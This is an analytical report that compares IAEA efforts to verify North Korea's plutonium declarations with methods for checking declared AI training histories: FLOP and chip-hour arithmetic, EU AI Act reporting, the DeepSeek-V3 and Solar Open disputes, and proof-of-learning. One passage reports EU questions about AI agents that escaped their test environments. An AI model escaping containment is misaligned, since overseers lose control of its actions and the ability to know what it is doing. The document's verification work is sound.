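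The reactor records and the IAEA's sample results could both be right if the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams. If the records accurately show that nearly all the first core stayed in place until 1994, North Korea could not have removed thousands of rods in 1989. It could still have reprocessed extra fuel from the IRT reactor, or a small number of extra rods from the 5 MWe reactor, which would be much easier to leave out of the records than half a core. A hundred of those rods would yield only about 160 grams of plutonium. A few small, undeclared reprocessing campaigns could therefore explain the glove-box dates without giving North Korea enough plutonium for a bomb.

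Lewis still saw reasons to suspect a larger amount: the discrepancies the IAEA found, the 70-day shutdown and the camouflaged waste site. But he concluded that they did not prove North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb before 2002. He described the choice as between roughly 90 grams and as much as 9 kilograms, a hundredfold difference.

North Korea's later production made the disputed plutonium less important. Albright and colleagues report their institute's 2007 estimate that the country had produced 46 to 64 kilograms of plutonium in total, including what was still in irradiated fuel. The 8 or 9 kilograms that Lewis reports for the early years would be between an eighth and a fifth of that total. In 1993, the same amount would have determined whether North Korea had enough plutonium for even one bomb.

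## What the IAEA did when the mismatch was not explained

The IAEA asked North Korea for explanations, further samples and operating records, and also looked for undeclared waste. In September 1992 its officials visited places that were not in the Initial Report.

### Two suspected waste sites

American satellite photographs taken over many years drew attention to two places near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Albright describes them in his 1994 article.

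One was an outdoor waste store that analysts linked to the IRT reactor, across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors. Early photographs show a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes for liquid and solid waste. Stores at other Soviet-supplied research reactors have the same pattern, and a Western official told Albright that this one closely resembled a site in Iraq. In later photographs, earth and landscaping cover the structure. The declared store was new and almost unused, but the IRT reactor had been running since 1975 at the latest, so its earlier waste must have gone somewhere else.

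The other site was a 50-metre-long building behind a small ridge, about 150 metres east of the laboratory. It has two storeys in early photographs but only one in later ones, because somebody had piled earth around the lower storey. The photographs also show two trenches between the building and the laboratory, which suggested buried pipes. In his 2000 talk, Albright dated the trenches to the winter of 1991–92, a few months before the first inspection.

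The photographs are better evidence of concealment than of waste. Armies also bank earth against buildings to protect them from blast, and trenches can carry water or power lines. The outdoor store's distinctive layout is harder to explain innocently. But if the store served only the IRT reactor, its contents were probably linked to grams of plutonium rather than kilograms. The building mattered more for the larger estimates because the trenches ran to it from the reprocessing plant.

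### The visit of 14 September 1992

After Blix's tour in May, North Korea had invited IAEA officials to visit any site they liked, including undeclared ones. They took up the offer in September. According to Albright's talk, their escorts drove them on a Friday to a coal plant south of the building they had asked to see and refused to take them any further, but relented the following Monday. The IAEA's 1993 report gives the dates as 11 and 14 September, which were a Friday and a Monday. The report says only that one of the two sites had nothing to do with nuclear work. That site was presumably the coal plant.

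On the Monday, the inspectors had to leave their safeguards equipment at a checkpoint, and military officers escorted them from there. They saw what looked like a one-storey building containing sensitive military equipment. They detected nothing unusual, and some doubted that it was a waste site. Albright says their equipment was not sensitive enough, but since they had left at least some of it behind, it is unclear what they could have measured.

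His two accounts of the visit differ. In 1994 he wrote that the inspectors saw no evidence of a basement. In 2000 he said they had noticed freshly moved earth against the walls, and floor slabs like those they would have expected in the two-storey building. Both accounts could be accurate if these details meant little to the inspectors until they learned what the building had looked like before.

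Albright also gives different accounts of how the inspectors knew where to go. In 1994 he wrote that they visited before the IAEA received the American intelligence, but in 2000 he said the United States had already told the agency where to look. According to the IAEA's report, the agency had reason to suspect the sites before the visits and learned of the lower level afterwards. The simplest explanation is that the United States first gave a location and later provided the detailed pictures.

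### What the waste could have shown

Waste from the building could have been one of the missing matches Blix described. If its plutonium had the same isotopic composition as the unexplained residue in the glove boxes, it would have been strong evidence of an undeclared reprocessing campaign.

It could also have shown how much fuel North Korea had reprocessed. About six in every hundred fissions produce an atom of caesium-137. This comes to roughly 0.04 grams for each megawatt-day of heat, compared with 0.9 grams of plutonium. Reprocessing sends nearly all the caesium into the waste. After a correction for radioactive decay:

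plutonium in the reprocessed fuel ≈ 23 × caesium-137 in the waste

By this rough calculation, the damaged rods would have left about 6 grams of caesium-137, and half the core would have left about 300 grams. To measure this, inspectors would have needed the volume of liquid in each tank and representative samples, including any solids at the bottom, but not the amount of plutonium the plant had lost.

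The result would still have been a minimum, because North Korea could have stored more waste elsewhere. For the same reason, an empty basement would have removed one reason for suspicion but would not have explained the samples.

### From a request to a special inspection

At the end of November 1992, Blix told North Korea's minister for atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, that the IAEA needed to go back to the building and take samples below ground. In a cable on 22 December, he said the agency only wanted to know what the spaces under the floor were for, and might also need to see a second site. In January, senior IAEA officials visiting North Korea identified the second site as the outdoor store. North Korea refused access to both.

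Blix then invoked Article 73(b) of the safeguards agreement, which allows a special inspection (one in addition to routine inspections, or at places they don't cover) if the IAEA considers a state's information "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The agency could therefore invoke the article without showing that North Korea had lied.

However, under Article 77, the IAEA obtains access to additional places "in agreement with" the state. Disputes over access would normally go through a settlement procedure, which could take a long time. But Article 18 allows the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, to call on the state to act without delay if the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verification. The Board used these words in February.

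The main steps, according to the IAEA's report, were:

- 9 February 1993: Blix formally requests more information and access to both sites, and attaches a list of the main inconsistencies.
- 20–21 February: Choi brings a delegation to Vienna, but the talks make no meaningful progress.
- 25 February: the Board declares access essential and urgent, and asks Blix to report back within a month.
- 10 March: North Korea puts off a decision on receiving inspectors, citing the Team Spirit military exercise and a "state of semi-war".
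- 12 March: North Korea announces that it is withdrawing from the NPT.
- 18 March: the Board confirms that the safeguards agreement is still in force.
- 1 April: the Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and decides to report it to the UN Security Council.

Fischer says the Board gave North Korea three months to comply, but the resolution gives one month. He may have been thinking of the three months' notice a state must give before leaving the NPT. Because of that notice period, the safeguards agreement still bound North Korea when the Board made its finding.

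### What the Board found

On 1 April, the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Blix had reported that the country was denying access to the two sites and the requested information, and refusing the ordinary inspections needed to check the Initial Report. The Board also found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons.

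The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium or built a bomb, or that the two sites held waste. Both of its findings would have been just as valid if the undeclared plutonium had amounted to a few grams and the building had been an ordinary military store.

The IAEA asked for access because of the laboratory results, but the breach it reported was North Korea's refusal to grant it. The agency could prove the refusal from letters and telexes, without asking the Board to judge a dispute about isotopes. Some member states may have drawn stronger conclusions in private, but the Board did not need to agree on them.

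### North Korea's objections

North Korea's main objection was that both places were military sites with no nuclear purpose. In its withdrawal statement, the government said that if it opened one military site, the United States would demand another the next day, until all of them were exposed. North Korea was technically still at war, so the concern had some basis. The IAEA replied that it had no interest in non-nuclear military matters, but that military status could not exempt a site from inspection if the agency had reason to think the site was relevant. On 19 March, Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as they did not weaken the inspection or prevent sampling.

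Choi wrote on 30 March that his country had already let the IAEA into important military sites. This was evidence of past co-operation, but it also weakened his objection, because it suggested that the two sides could arrange such visits.

North Korea also said that the United States, a hostile state, had fabricated the intelligence, and that accepting the inspection would legitimise spying. The IAEA answered that its own samples and North Korea's statements had cast doubt on the Initial Report, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

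The order of events supports the IAEA on this point, since the first inconsistencies appeared in July and the detailed pictures came later. But the samples did not identify the building or the outdoor store. To identify those, the agency seems to have relied on the United States, which could choose what to show it. The United States was later wrong about Kumchang-ri, and a visit to the site exposed the mistake. This is a reason both to treat satellite pictures cautiously and to inspect the sites they show. Fischer thinks the case set a useful precedent for the agency's access to national intelligence.

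North Korea also made a broader charge of partiality. It complained that the IAEA ignored its demand for inspections of American nuclear weapons and bases in South Korea, and tolerated what it called moves towards nuclear armament by Japan and South Korea. Blix called the criticism unfair and pointed out that the Board had adopted its resolution without a vote. This was a sign of political support, but not evidence that the members had checked the science. A better answer to the complaint about American weapons is that the agency had no authority to inspect them, because the NPT requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons.

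Choi wrote on 16 March that Blix had accepted that "any mistake could be made in Agency inspection" and had promised a review. He complained that Blix had instead shown the inconsistencies to other member states without North Korea's agreement. Blix replied three days later, rejecting the charge of bias but not addressing this claim. Even if Choi quoted him accurately, Blix had admitted only that an inspection can go wrong, not that this one had. The complaint about procedure is weaker because the two sides had discussed the results in Vienna and North Korea for months before the IAEA went to the Board.

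### How the request ended

On 11 May 1993 the Security Council voted 13 to 0 to invite North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. According to Fischer, it agreed to normal inspections of the seven sites it had declared but continued to refuse access to the two suspected ones.

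In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons-grade plutonium. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its Initial Report until a significant portion of the new reactors had been built, but it had to do so before the key nuclear components arrived. Fischer describes this as an American decision to accept uncertainty about past plutonium in order to stop new production. The agreement broke down in December 2002, before the project reached that stage.

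### Reading the reactor's graphite

The IAEA could also have looked for evidence inside North Korea's declared 5 MWe reactor. Its graphite stays in place when operators change the fuel, so the changes that neutrons cause in the graphite build up over the reactor's whole life.

Graphite contains traces of boron, which in nature is 19.9 per cent boron-10 and 80.1 per cent boron-11, a ratio of about 4 boron-11 atoms to each boron-10 atom. The ratio rises as neutrons pass through the graphite, because boron-10 readily absorbs them and turns into lithium, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any. Neutrons also make the plutonium, so the ratio can be used to estimate how much plutonium the nearby fuel has produced.

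Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, explains how inspectors could apply this at Yongbyon. The physicist Steve Fetter had proposed the method in 1993, and PNNL developed it into a practical tool. It has four steps:

1. Choose an impurity that suits the reactor. Boron works well where the graphite has absorbed relatively few neutrons, and titanium where it has absorbed many.
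2. Drill out small cylinders of graphite, about 1 centimetre across and 2 centimetres long, at selected points, and measure the isotopes.
3. Use a computer model of the reactor to convert each ratio into the plutonium produced in the fuel beside it.
4. Fit a smooth three-dimensional map to these values and add up the plutonium over the whole core.

Kang had no graphite from Yongbyon, so he used simulated measurements from 200 points in a quarter of the core. His method gave a total of 42.84 kilograms of plutonium, compared with 42.39 kilograms in the model that had generated the measurements. The two differ by about 1 per cent, which shows that the calculation works when the reactor behaves like the model. Real graphite would be a harder test, although Kang reports that the method gave accurate results at the American plutonium reactors at Hanford.

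Sampling only a quarter of the core assumes that all four quarters received similar numbers of neutrons, but North Korea denied that this was true in the early years. Inspectors would therefore have to sample every side.

A later simulation gives a simple formula for the whole reactor. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, estimated that it had produced about 77 kilograms of plutonium by 2020. They fitted this relation, shown here with rounded numbers:

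plutonium (kg) ≈ 32 × ln(boron-11 / boron-10) − 45

By this formula, a ratio of 4 gives a total of roughly zero, and a ratio of 45 gives about 77 kilograms. Every extra 7 kilograms raises the ratio by about 24 per cent. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate that even a 2 per cent measurement error would change the total by less than a kilogram, although errors in the reactor model would add to the uncertainty.

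In 1994, inspectors could have combined the total from the graphite with measurements of the fuel:

plutonium removed earlier = total produced − plutonium still in the fuel

The calculation would have given about 0.1 kilograms if North Korea had removed only the damaged rods, and about 7 kilograms if it had removed half the core. It could have been off by a kilogram or two and still distinguished these cases. It would not have tested the IRT scenario, because the graphite belonged to the other reactor, and it could not have shown whether anyone had separated the missing plutonium.

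As a more direct test, the IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core to see whether they had been there since 1986. In May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly and refused to let inspectors select rods, so they could no longer tell where in the core each rod had been.

Inspectors could still have estimated the average plutonium content from a random sample of rods, even without knowing where each rod came from. North Korea made this impossible when it reprocessed the fuel in 2003.

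The graphite would still show how much plutonium the reactor has produced in total, if nobody has replaced it. But inspectors would now also have to subtract all later production to work out how much North Korea removed before 1994. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt list four periods of operation between 2003 and 2018, each producing 12 to 13 kilograms, with an uncertainty of about 2 kilograms. Together, these uncertainties could hide most or all of the disputed plutonium unless North Korea provided reliable records.

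The estimated remaining stock is 40.4 ± 8.0 kilograms if North Korea discharged no fuel before 1994, and 45.7 ± 9.5 kilograms if it replaced the whole core in 1989. The two ranges mostly overlap.

### Reconstructing fuel from waste

Unlike graphite, waste can provide information about individual batches of fuel. Antonio Figueroa and Malte Göttsche tested this in early simulations with one batch and with a mixture of two. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) extended the work with two larger sets of simulated tests. Its program works much like the Yongbyon simulation by Jung, Bosse and Göttsche.

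The first set used unmixed waste from three types of reactor, one of them modelled on the 5 MWe reactor. The program identified the reactor type correctly in 598 of 600 tests. For the Yongbyon type, its 95 per cent range contained the true burn-up in 197 of 200 tests. The ranges were also generally much narrower than the ones the program started with, which matters because even a very wide range can be well calibrated.

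This kind of analysis might help determine whether the extra plutonium came from the IRT reactor or the 5 MWe reactor, which the IAEA could not do in 1992. But the other two types in the tests were power reactors, so the results do not show that the program could recognise waste from a small research reactor.

Mixed waste was much harder to analyse. In the second set of tests, Jung and colleagues combined two batches from a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of power station. The program usually succeeded when at least one batch had a high burn-up, but mostly failed when both were low. It could then establish only that the burn-up was probably below 15,000 MWd/t. Even the low batches had burn-ups of 1,500 and 3,000 MWd/t, far above the 300 to 330 indicated by the plutonium samples from Yongbyon. The later Yongbyon simulation did better partly because it used ratios chosen for such low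 values.

### Detecting waste through a wall

Another possible method would not require inspectors to enter the suspected building. Decaying fission products emit particles called antineutrinos, nearly all of which pass through concrete and earth. A large tank of liquid that flashes when an antineutrino interacts with it can detect a tiny fraction of them.

*Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) considers how long a neutrino detector would need to detect waste from a complete core of North Korea's 5 MWe reactor, which it equates to about 8 kilograms of plutonium. At 25 metres, detection would take one to two tonne-years (the detector's mass multiplied by its running time), or roughly two and a half to five months with a 5-tonne detector. At 100 metres, it would take 50–200 tonne-years, or 10 to 40 years with the same detector, mainly because antineutrinos from the nearby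 reactor obscure the signal.

An antineutrino detector could also have tested North Korea's account of the reactor itself, because uranium and plutonium give off antineutrinos with different energies when they split. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, simulated the access the IAEA actually had. They concluded that two independent methods would have given strong evidence of a second core if North Korea had replaced the first one in 1989. Their detector would fit in a shipping container, but they assumed modern equipment that inspectors did not have in 1992. One of the methods, which measured waste, would also have required North Korea to let inspectors park the container near a building it called a military secret.

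### What remains of the evidence

North Korea reprocessed fuel from all the main operating periods up to 2018, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt mention signs that the reactor was running again in 2021. This has affected each type of evidence differently.

| Evidence | What it could show about 1989–91 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Dust in the glove boxes | When workers purified plutonium, and its isotopes | Later work has added newer dust. By 2026, a 10 per cent error in the americium ratio would shift a date from 1990 by about 20 months, compared with ten weeks in 1992 |
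| Waste in the laboratory's tanks | Burn-up and the amount of fuel reprocessed | Waste from later fuel has probably mixed with it. About 44 per cent of the caesium-137 from 1990 will remain in 2026 |
| Waste at the suspected sites, if there was any | The same, for undeclared fuel | Only radioactive decay, if North Korea left it alone |
| Fuel unloaded in 1994 | Whether it had been in the reactor since 1986 | North Korea lost the rods' positions in 1994 and reprocessed the fuel in 2003 |
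| Reactor graphite | Total plutonium produced in the 5 MWe reactor | Still usable if nobody has replaced it, but later operation has nearly tripled the total |

If North Korea hid waste at the two sites and has not moved or added to it, that waste may now be the best surviving evidence. It would have stayed separate from the waste the laboratory produced after 2003, and inspectors could still use its caesium to estimate how much fuel it came from.

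## Checking whether a declared AI training history adds up

A developer that declares how it trained an AI model is describing past production, as North Korea did in its Initial Report. Some of the numbers in such a declaration can be checked against one another. The size of the model and the amount of training data determine roughly how much arithmetic the training required, while the number of chips and their running time limit how much arithmetic was possible. If the training required more than the chips could have done, something in the declaration is wrong.

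### What training involves

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The weights normally start random. During training, computers work through a huge collection of text, compare each prediction with the words that follow, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

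This first stage, pre-training, has usually taken most of the computing. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for example by training on sample answers or rewarding good results. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or adjusts weights. During a run, developers save checkpoints (copies of the weights), partly so they can restart after a fault.

The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation.

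A declaration could state:

- the type and number of chips, and how long they ran
- the number of tokens, and where the data came from
- the number of weights and the total FLOP
- the electricity used
- any earlier models whose weights or outputs went into the new one

A training transcript would go much further and include the data in order, the settings, the code and the checkpoints.

### What developers must report

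The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document much of the first list. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers whose models were already on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

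The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The other figures are mostly for the authorities. Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice record them on its *Model Documentation Form*, which sets out who may see each item:

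| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | No |
| Total FLOP | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
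| Energy used | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Released models that the developer modified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained the data, including any models that generated it | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories give the authorities this information only when the AI Office asks for it, and the Office may ask only for what it or a national authority needs. The Act also protects trade secrets, so outsiders will not normally see the figures unless a developer publishes them.

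The form is not detailed enough for a thorough check. Developers may round chip-days to one significant figure, so "1 × 10⁵" could mean anything from 95,000 to almost 150,000. The form has no separate entry for the number of parameters a model uses per token, which can be far below the total. Its entry for earlier models covers only those previously on the market, so it could miss the developer's own unreleased models. The AI Office can ask for further information, but it would first need to know which details to request.

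### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

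According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Both are mostly about whether developers have the required safeguards and documents. Checking whether the figures in those documents are true would be a further step.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that by November the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers. The Office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report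 doesn't ensure a complete account, particularly if companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, as Virkkunen also said.

### Comparing the arithmetic with the chips

For a large language model that uses all its parameters for every token, the European Commission gives this approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from adding up the two parts of a training step. To make a prediction, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations for each parameter.

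The chips provide a second estimate:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's rated maximum. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for useful arithmetic, and it is well below 100 per cent because chips have to wait for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples. For a large run, about 30 to 50 per cent would be unsurprising.

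Developers may use either method, and the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent. But comparing the two results tests the declaration only if the inputs come from separate records. A developer who calculates the FLOP from the model and then works backwards to the chip-hours will always get two matching figures.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough figures about its V3 model for anyone to do this calculation. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it contains many blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Because the inactive parameters take almost no part in the arithmetic,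 the calculation uses the active ones:

- FLOP required: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴
- chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 billion seconds
- average speed: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second, so DeepSeek's chips would have averaged about 35 per cent of their peak, which is believable for a well-run cluster.

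The peak of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did part of the work with less precise 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is about twice as high. Measured against the higher peak, utilisation was about 17 per cent. The most suitable peak for comparison lies between the two and depends on how much of the work used each format.

The check can catch a large error. If somebody claimed that all 671 billion parameters were active for every token, the same hours would imply that each chip ran at about 6,200 trillion FLOP per second. That is more than three times the chip's peak 8-bit speed, which better software cannot raise.

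Smaller errors could easily go undetected. If the chips ran at half their peak 16-bit speed, the declared hours would have allowed 44 per cent more arithmetic than DeepSeek's figures require. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the hours would have allowed nearly three times the required amount. DeepSeek could therefore have trained on considerably more text than it declared without the numbers looking impossible.

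DeepSeek released the weights, so outsiders can count the parameters and work out how many are active, but they cannot count the training tokens or GPU hours from the weights. The declared hours agree with DeepSeek's other figures, since 2.664 million GPU hours on its 2,048 chips comes to 54 days, and the company says pre-training took less than two months. But the total also exactly equals the 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by the 180,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek gives for each trillion. An inspector would want to check the total against the logs, because the company may have calculated it from a rounded rate instead of adding up the logged hours, which would make the agreement weak evidence.

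### Checking against electricity

Electricity records could provide a more independent check because a power company or data-centre operator may hold them. An H800 is rated at up to about 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling use more. If the total came to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, an assumed figure, DeepSeek's pre-training would have used:

2.664 million hours × 1.2 kilowatts ≈ 3,200 megawatt-hours

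The declared hours would require a steady 2.5 megawatts for 54 days. A meter reading of only a third of this would cast serious doubt on them. A much higher reading would show that the building had also done other work, which might be ordinary work for customers or an undeclared training run.

The energy figure on an EU form may not provide this check. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that developers who do not know a model's energy consumption may base it on the computing resources they used. A figure calculated from chip-hours will agree with those chip-hours even if they are wrong, so inspectors would need the meter readings themselves.

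Electricity use is also a better indicator of how long chips ran than of how much useful arithmetic they did, because a chip running inefficient software can draw nearly as much power as one running efficient software.

### A model with hours to spare

The same calculation gives a less tidy result for Solar Open 2, a model that the South Korean company Upstage released in July 2026. The model's public description, *Solar Open 2 250B*, gives about 12 trillion pre-training tokens and 2 million hours on Nvidia B200 chips. About 15 billion of the model's 250 billion parameters are active for each token.

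| | DeepSeek-V3 | Solar Open 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 15 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 12 trillion |
| Declared chip-hours | 2.664 million, for pre-training | 2 million, for "training" |
| FLOP required for pre-training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Implied speed per chip | 340 trillion FLOP per second | 150 trillion FLOP per second |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 35% | about 7% |

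The last figure uses a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second for the B200. At DeepSeek's 35 per cent, Solar Open 2's pre-training would have taken about 380,000 hours, leaving about 1.6 million hours unexplained.

Several innocent explanations are plausible. Upstage reports tokens for "pre-training" but hours for "training", so the hours may include post-training. They might also include test runs, and the software may have used a fairly new chip inefficiently. The approximation also omits some of the computation needed for very long texts, which Upstage designed the model to handle.

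An inspector should follow up on this mismatch, although it is not a sign of wrongdoing. An impossibly high speed shows that at least one figure is wrong, while a very low speed means that the chips had time for work the declaration does not describe. The inspector's obvious next step would be to request a breakdown of hours by stage.

### What agreement leaves open

Even if the declared figures agreed perfectly, they would cover only the declared run. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides about 17.9 million chip-hours a year, and the full declared training of DeepSeek-V3, including the later stages, used 2.788 million, or 16 per cent of that. An inspector could not tell from the V3 figures how the other 84 per cent was used, or what the company did on any other cluster. To check for undeclared runs, the inspector would need a record of everything the chips did and some assurance that there were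 no other chips.

A declaration can legitimately leave out some of this other work. The European Commission tells developers to count computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, but lets them leave out failed experiments in generating data and exploratory research that only taught their staff how to train better. These exclusions are reasonable for measuring one model, but they give a developer some room to relabel a discarded run as research.

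The undercount could have legal consequences. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. DeepSeek-V3's declared pre-training used about a third of that. A developer just above the threshold would have a reason to count as little as possible, and a 30 per cent undercount could put its declared total below the threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, 30 per cent is about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as all of Solar Open 2's pre-training.

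A declared history can also leave out the training of earlier models. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage initialised Solar Open 2 from Solar Open 1, transferring a shared core of 5.69 billion parameters. The Commission's rules count the computing behind reused weights, so an EU total for Solar Open 2 should include training done before its own run began. The formula would not reveal whether that training had been left out, because training on a token takes the same arithmetic whether the weights start out random or come from another model.

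The formula also doesn't show who wrote the text. A token takes the same amount of compute to process whether it comes from a novel, a website or another company's model. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek did this openly in V3's post-training, using one of its own R1 models to improve V3's reasoning. All of V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2 per cent of the total, so a stage that uses little compute can pass on abilities that took a lot of compute to develop elsewhere.

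The Commission lets developers who distil a model leave out the compute used to train the parent model. But if they generate training data that they do not publish, they must count the compute used to generate it, including any data they discard. Generating text takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. If a model the size of V3 generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best trillion, generating them all would take about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 23 per cent of the compute used to pre-train V3. The number of tokens in the final data set would not reveal this extra compute.

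### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

The best-known dispute over V3's history was about cost. DeepSeek put the cost of the full training at $5.576 million, and many people took this to be the cost of developing the model. In early 2025, critics objected that the real cost must have been far higher, since the company had also paid for chips, staff and years of research.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and DeepSeek states in its technical report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. At $3 an hour, the same training would cost $8.4 million. Buying the 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $61 million, much more than renting them for two months.

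Both sides could therefore be right. The critics had good reason to reject $5.576 million as the price of building a model like V3 from scratch, but that did not show that DeepSeek had misstated the cost of the training run.

Some critics also suspected that DeepSeek had more chips, or better ones, than it admitted. The arithmetic somewhat supports DeepSeek's account, since the declared chips could have done the declared work, but it cannot rule out the suspicion. If the run had taken twice as many hours, utilisation would have been about 17 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which is poor but possible.

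### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

Around the start of 2026, Upstage faced accusations in South Korea that it had made its model Solar Open 100B by copying GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and fine-tuning it. Solar Open 100B, which Upstage later used as the starting point for Solar Open 2, was a candidate in a government project to develop independent Korean models. If the accusation were true, the model would not have been the independent work the project was meant to support.

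At a briefing on 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the claim false and asked for an apology, Digital Today reported. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and some 2,000 more watched online. Kim said that Upstage had trained the model from scratch and that developers were allowed to refer to another model's architecture. He also showed training logs and checkpoints. The science ministry then confirmed that there would be another round of verification before its mid-January evaluation, according to KoreaTechDesk.

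Two models can share an architecture and still have entirely different weights, just as two reactors of the same type can have different operating histories. A similar architecture is therefore weak evidence that one model was copied from the other, while closely matching weights would be much stronger evidence.

The formula for FLOP could not have shown whether a company had copied a model, because the company could still declare a believable number of tokens and chip-hours. Independent records of chip or electricity use would have been more useful, since fine-tuning a copy takes far less computing than training a model of that size from scratch.

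Logs and checkpoints are better evidence than a denial. A model that starts from random weights is useless at first and improves gradually, so its early checkpoints should look very different from a copy of a finished model. But Upstage chose what to show, and an audience at a briefing cannot tell whether one checkpoint led to the next. To check that, somebody would have to examine the weights, or repeat part of the training and compare the results.

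## Testing a training record by recomputation and by traces in the model

An inspector can repeat part of a training run because each step is a defined calculation. Running the same code from one checkpoint, with the same settings and data, should produce the next checkpoint. A training transcript contains everything needed for this, so an inspector who receives one can rerun a few segments and check whether the resulting weights match the declared ones.

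### Rerunning part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this kind of check. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a disputed model, and customers to be able to check training they had paid someone else to do. It works like this:

1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings and the data that went into each step.
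2. It signs and timestamps the record, which includes hashes of the data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file.
3. The inspector tests whether the starting weights look random. If they came from an earlier model, she asks for that model's record too.
4. She loads one checkpoint, repeats the declared steps up to the next one, and measures how far her weights are from the declared weights.
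5. The segment passes if the distance is within an agreed tolerance.

The test of the starting weights is sensitive. Jia and colleagues tried it on two image-recognition networks, and the weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps in one and a single step in the other. At that point, both networks were still barely better than guessing. A developer who claimed that a copied, finished model was a random starting point would fail the test.

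Researchers have published ways to defeat early proof-of-learning schemes (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). Passing such a check therefore supports a training transcript but does not prove it.

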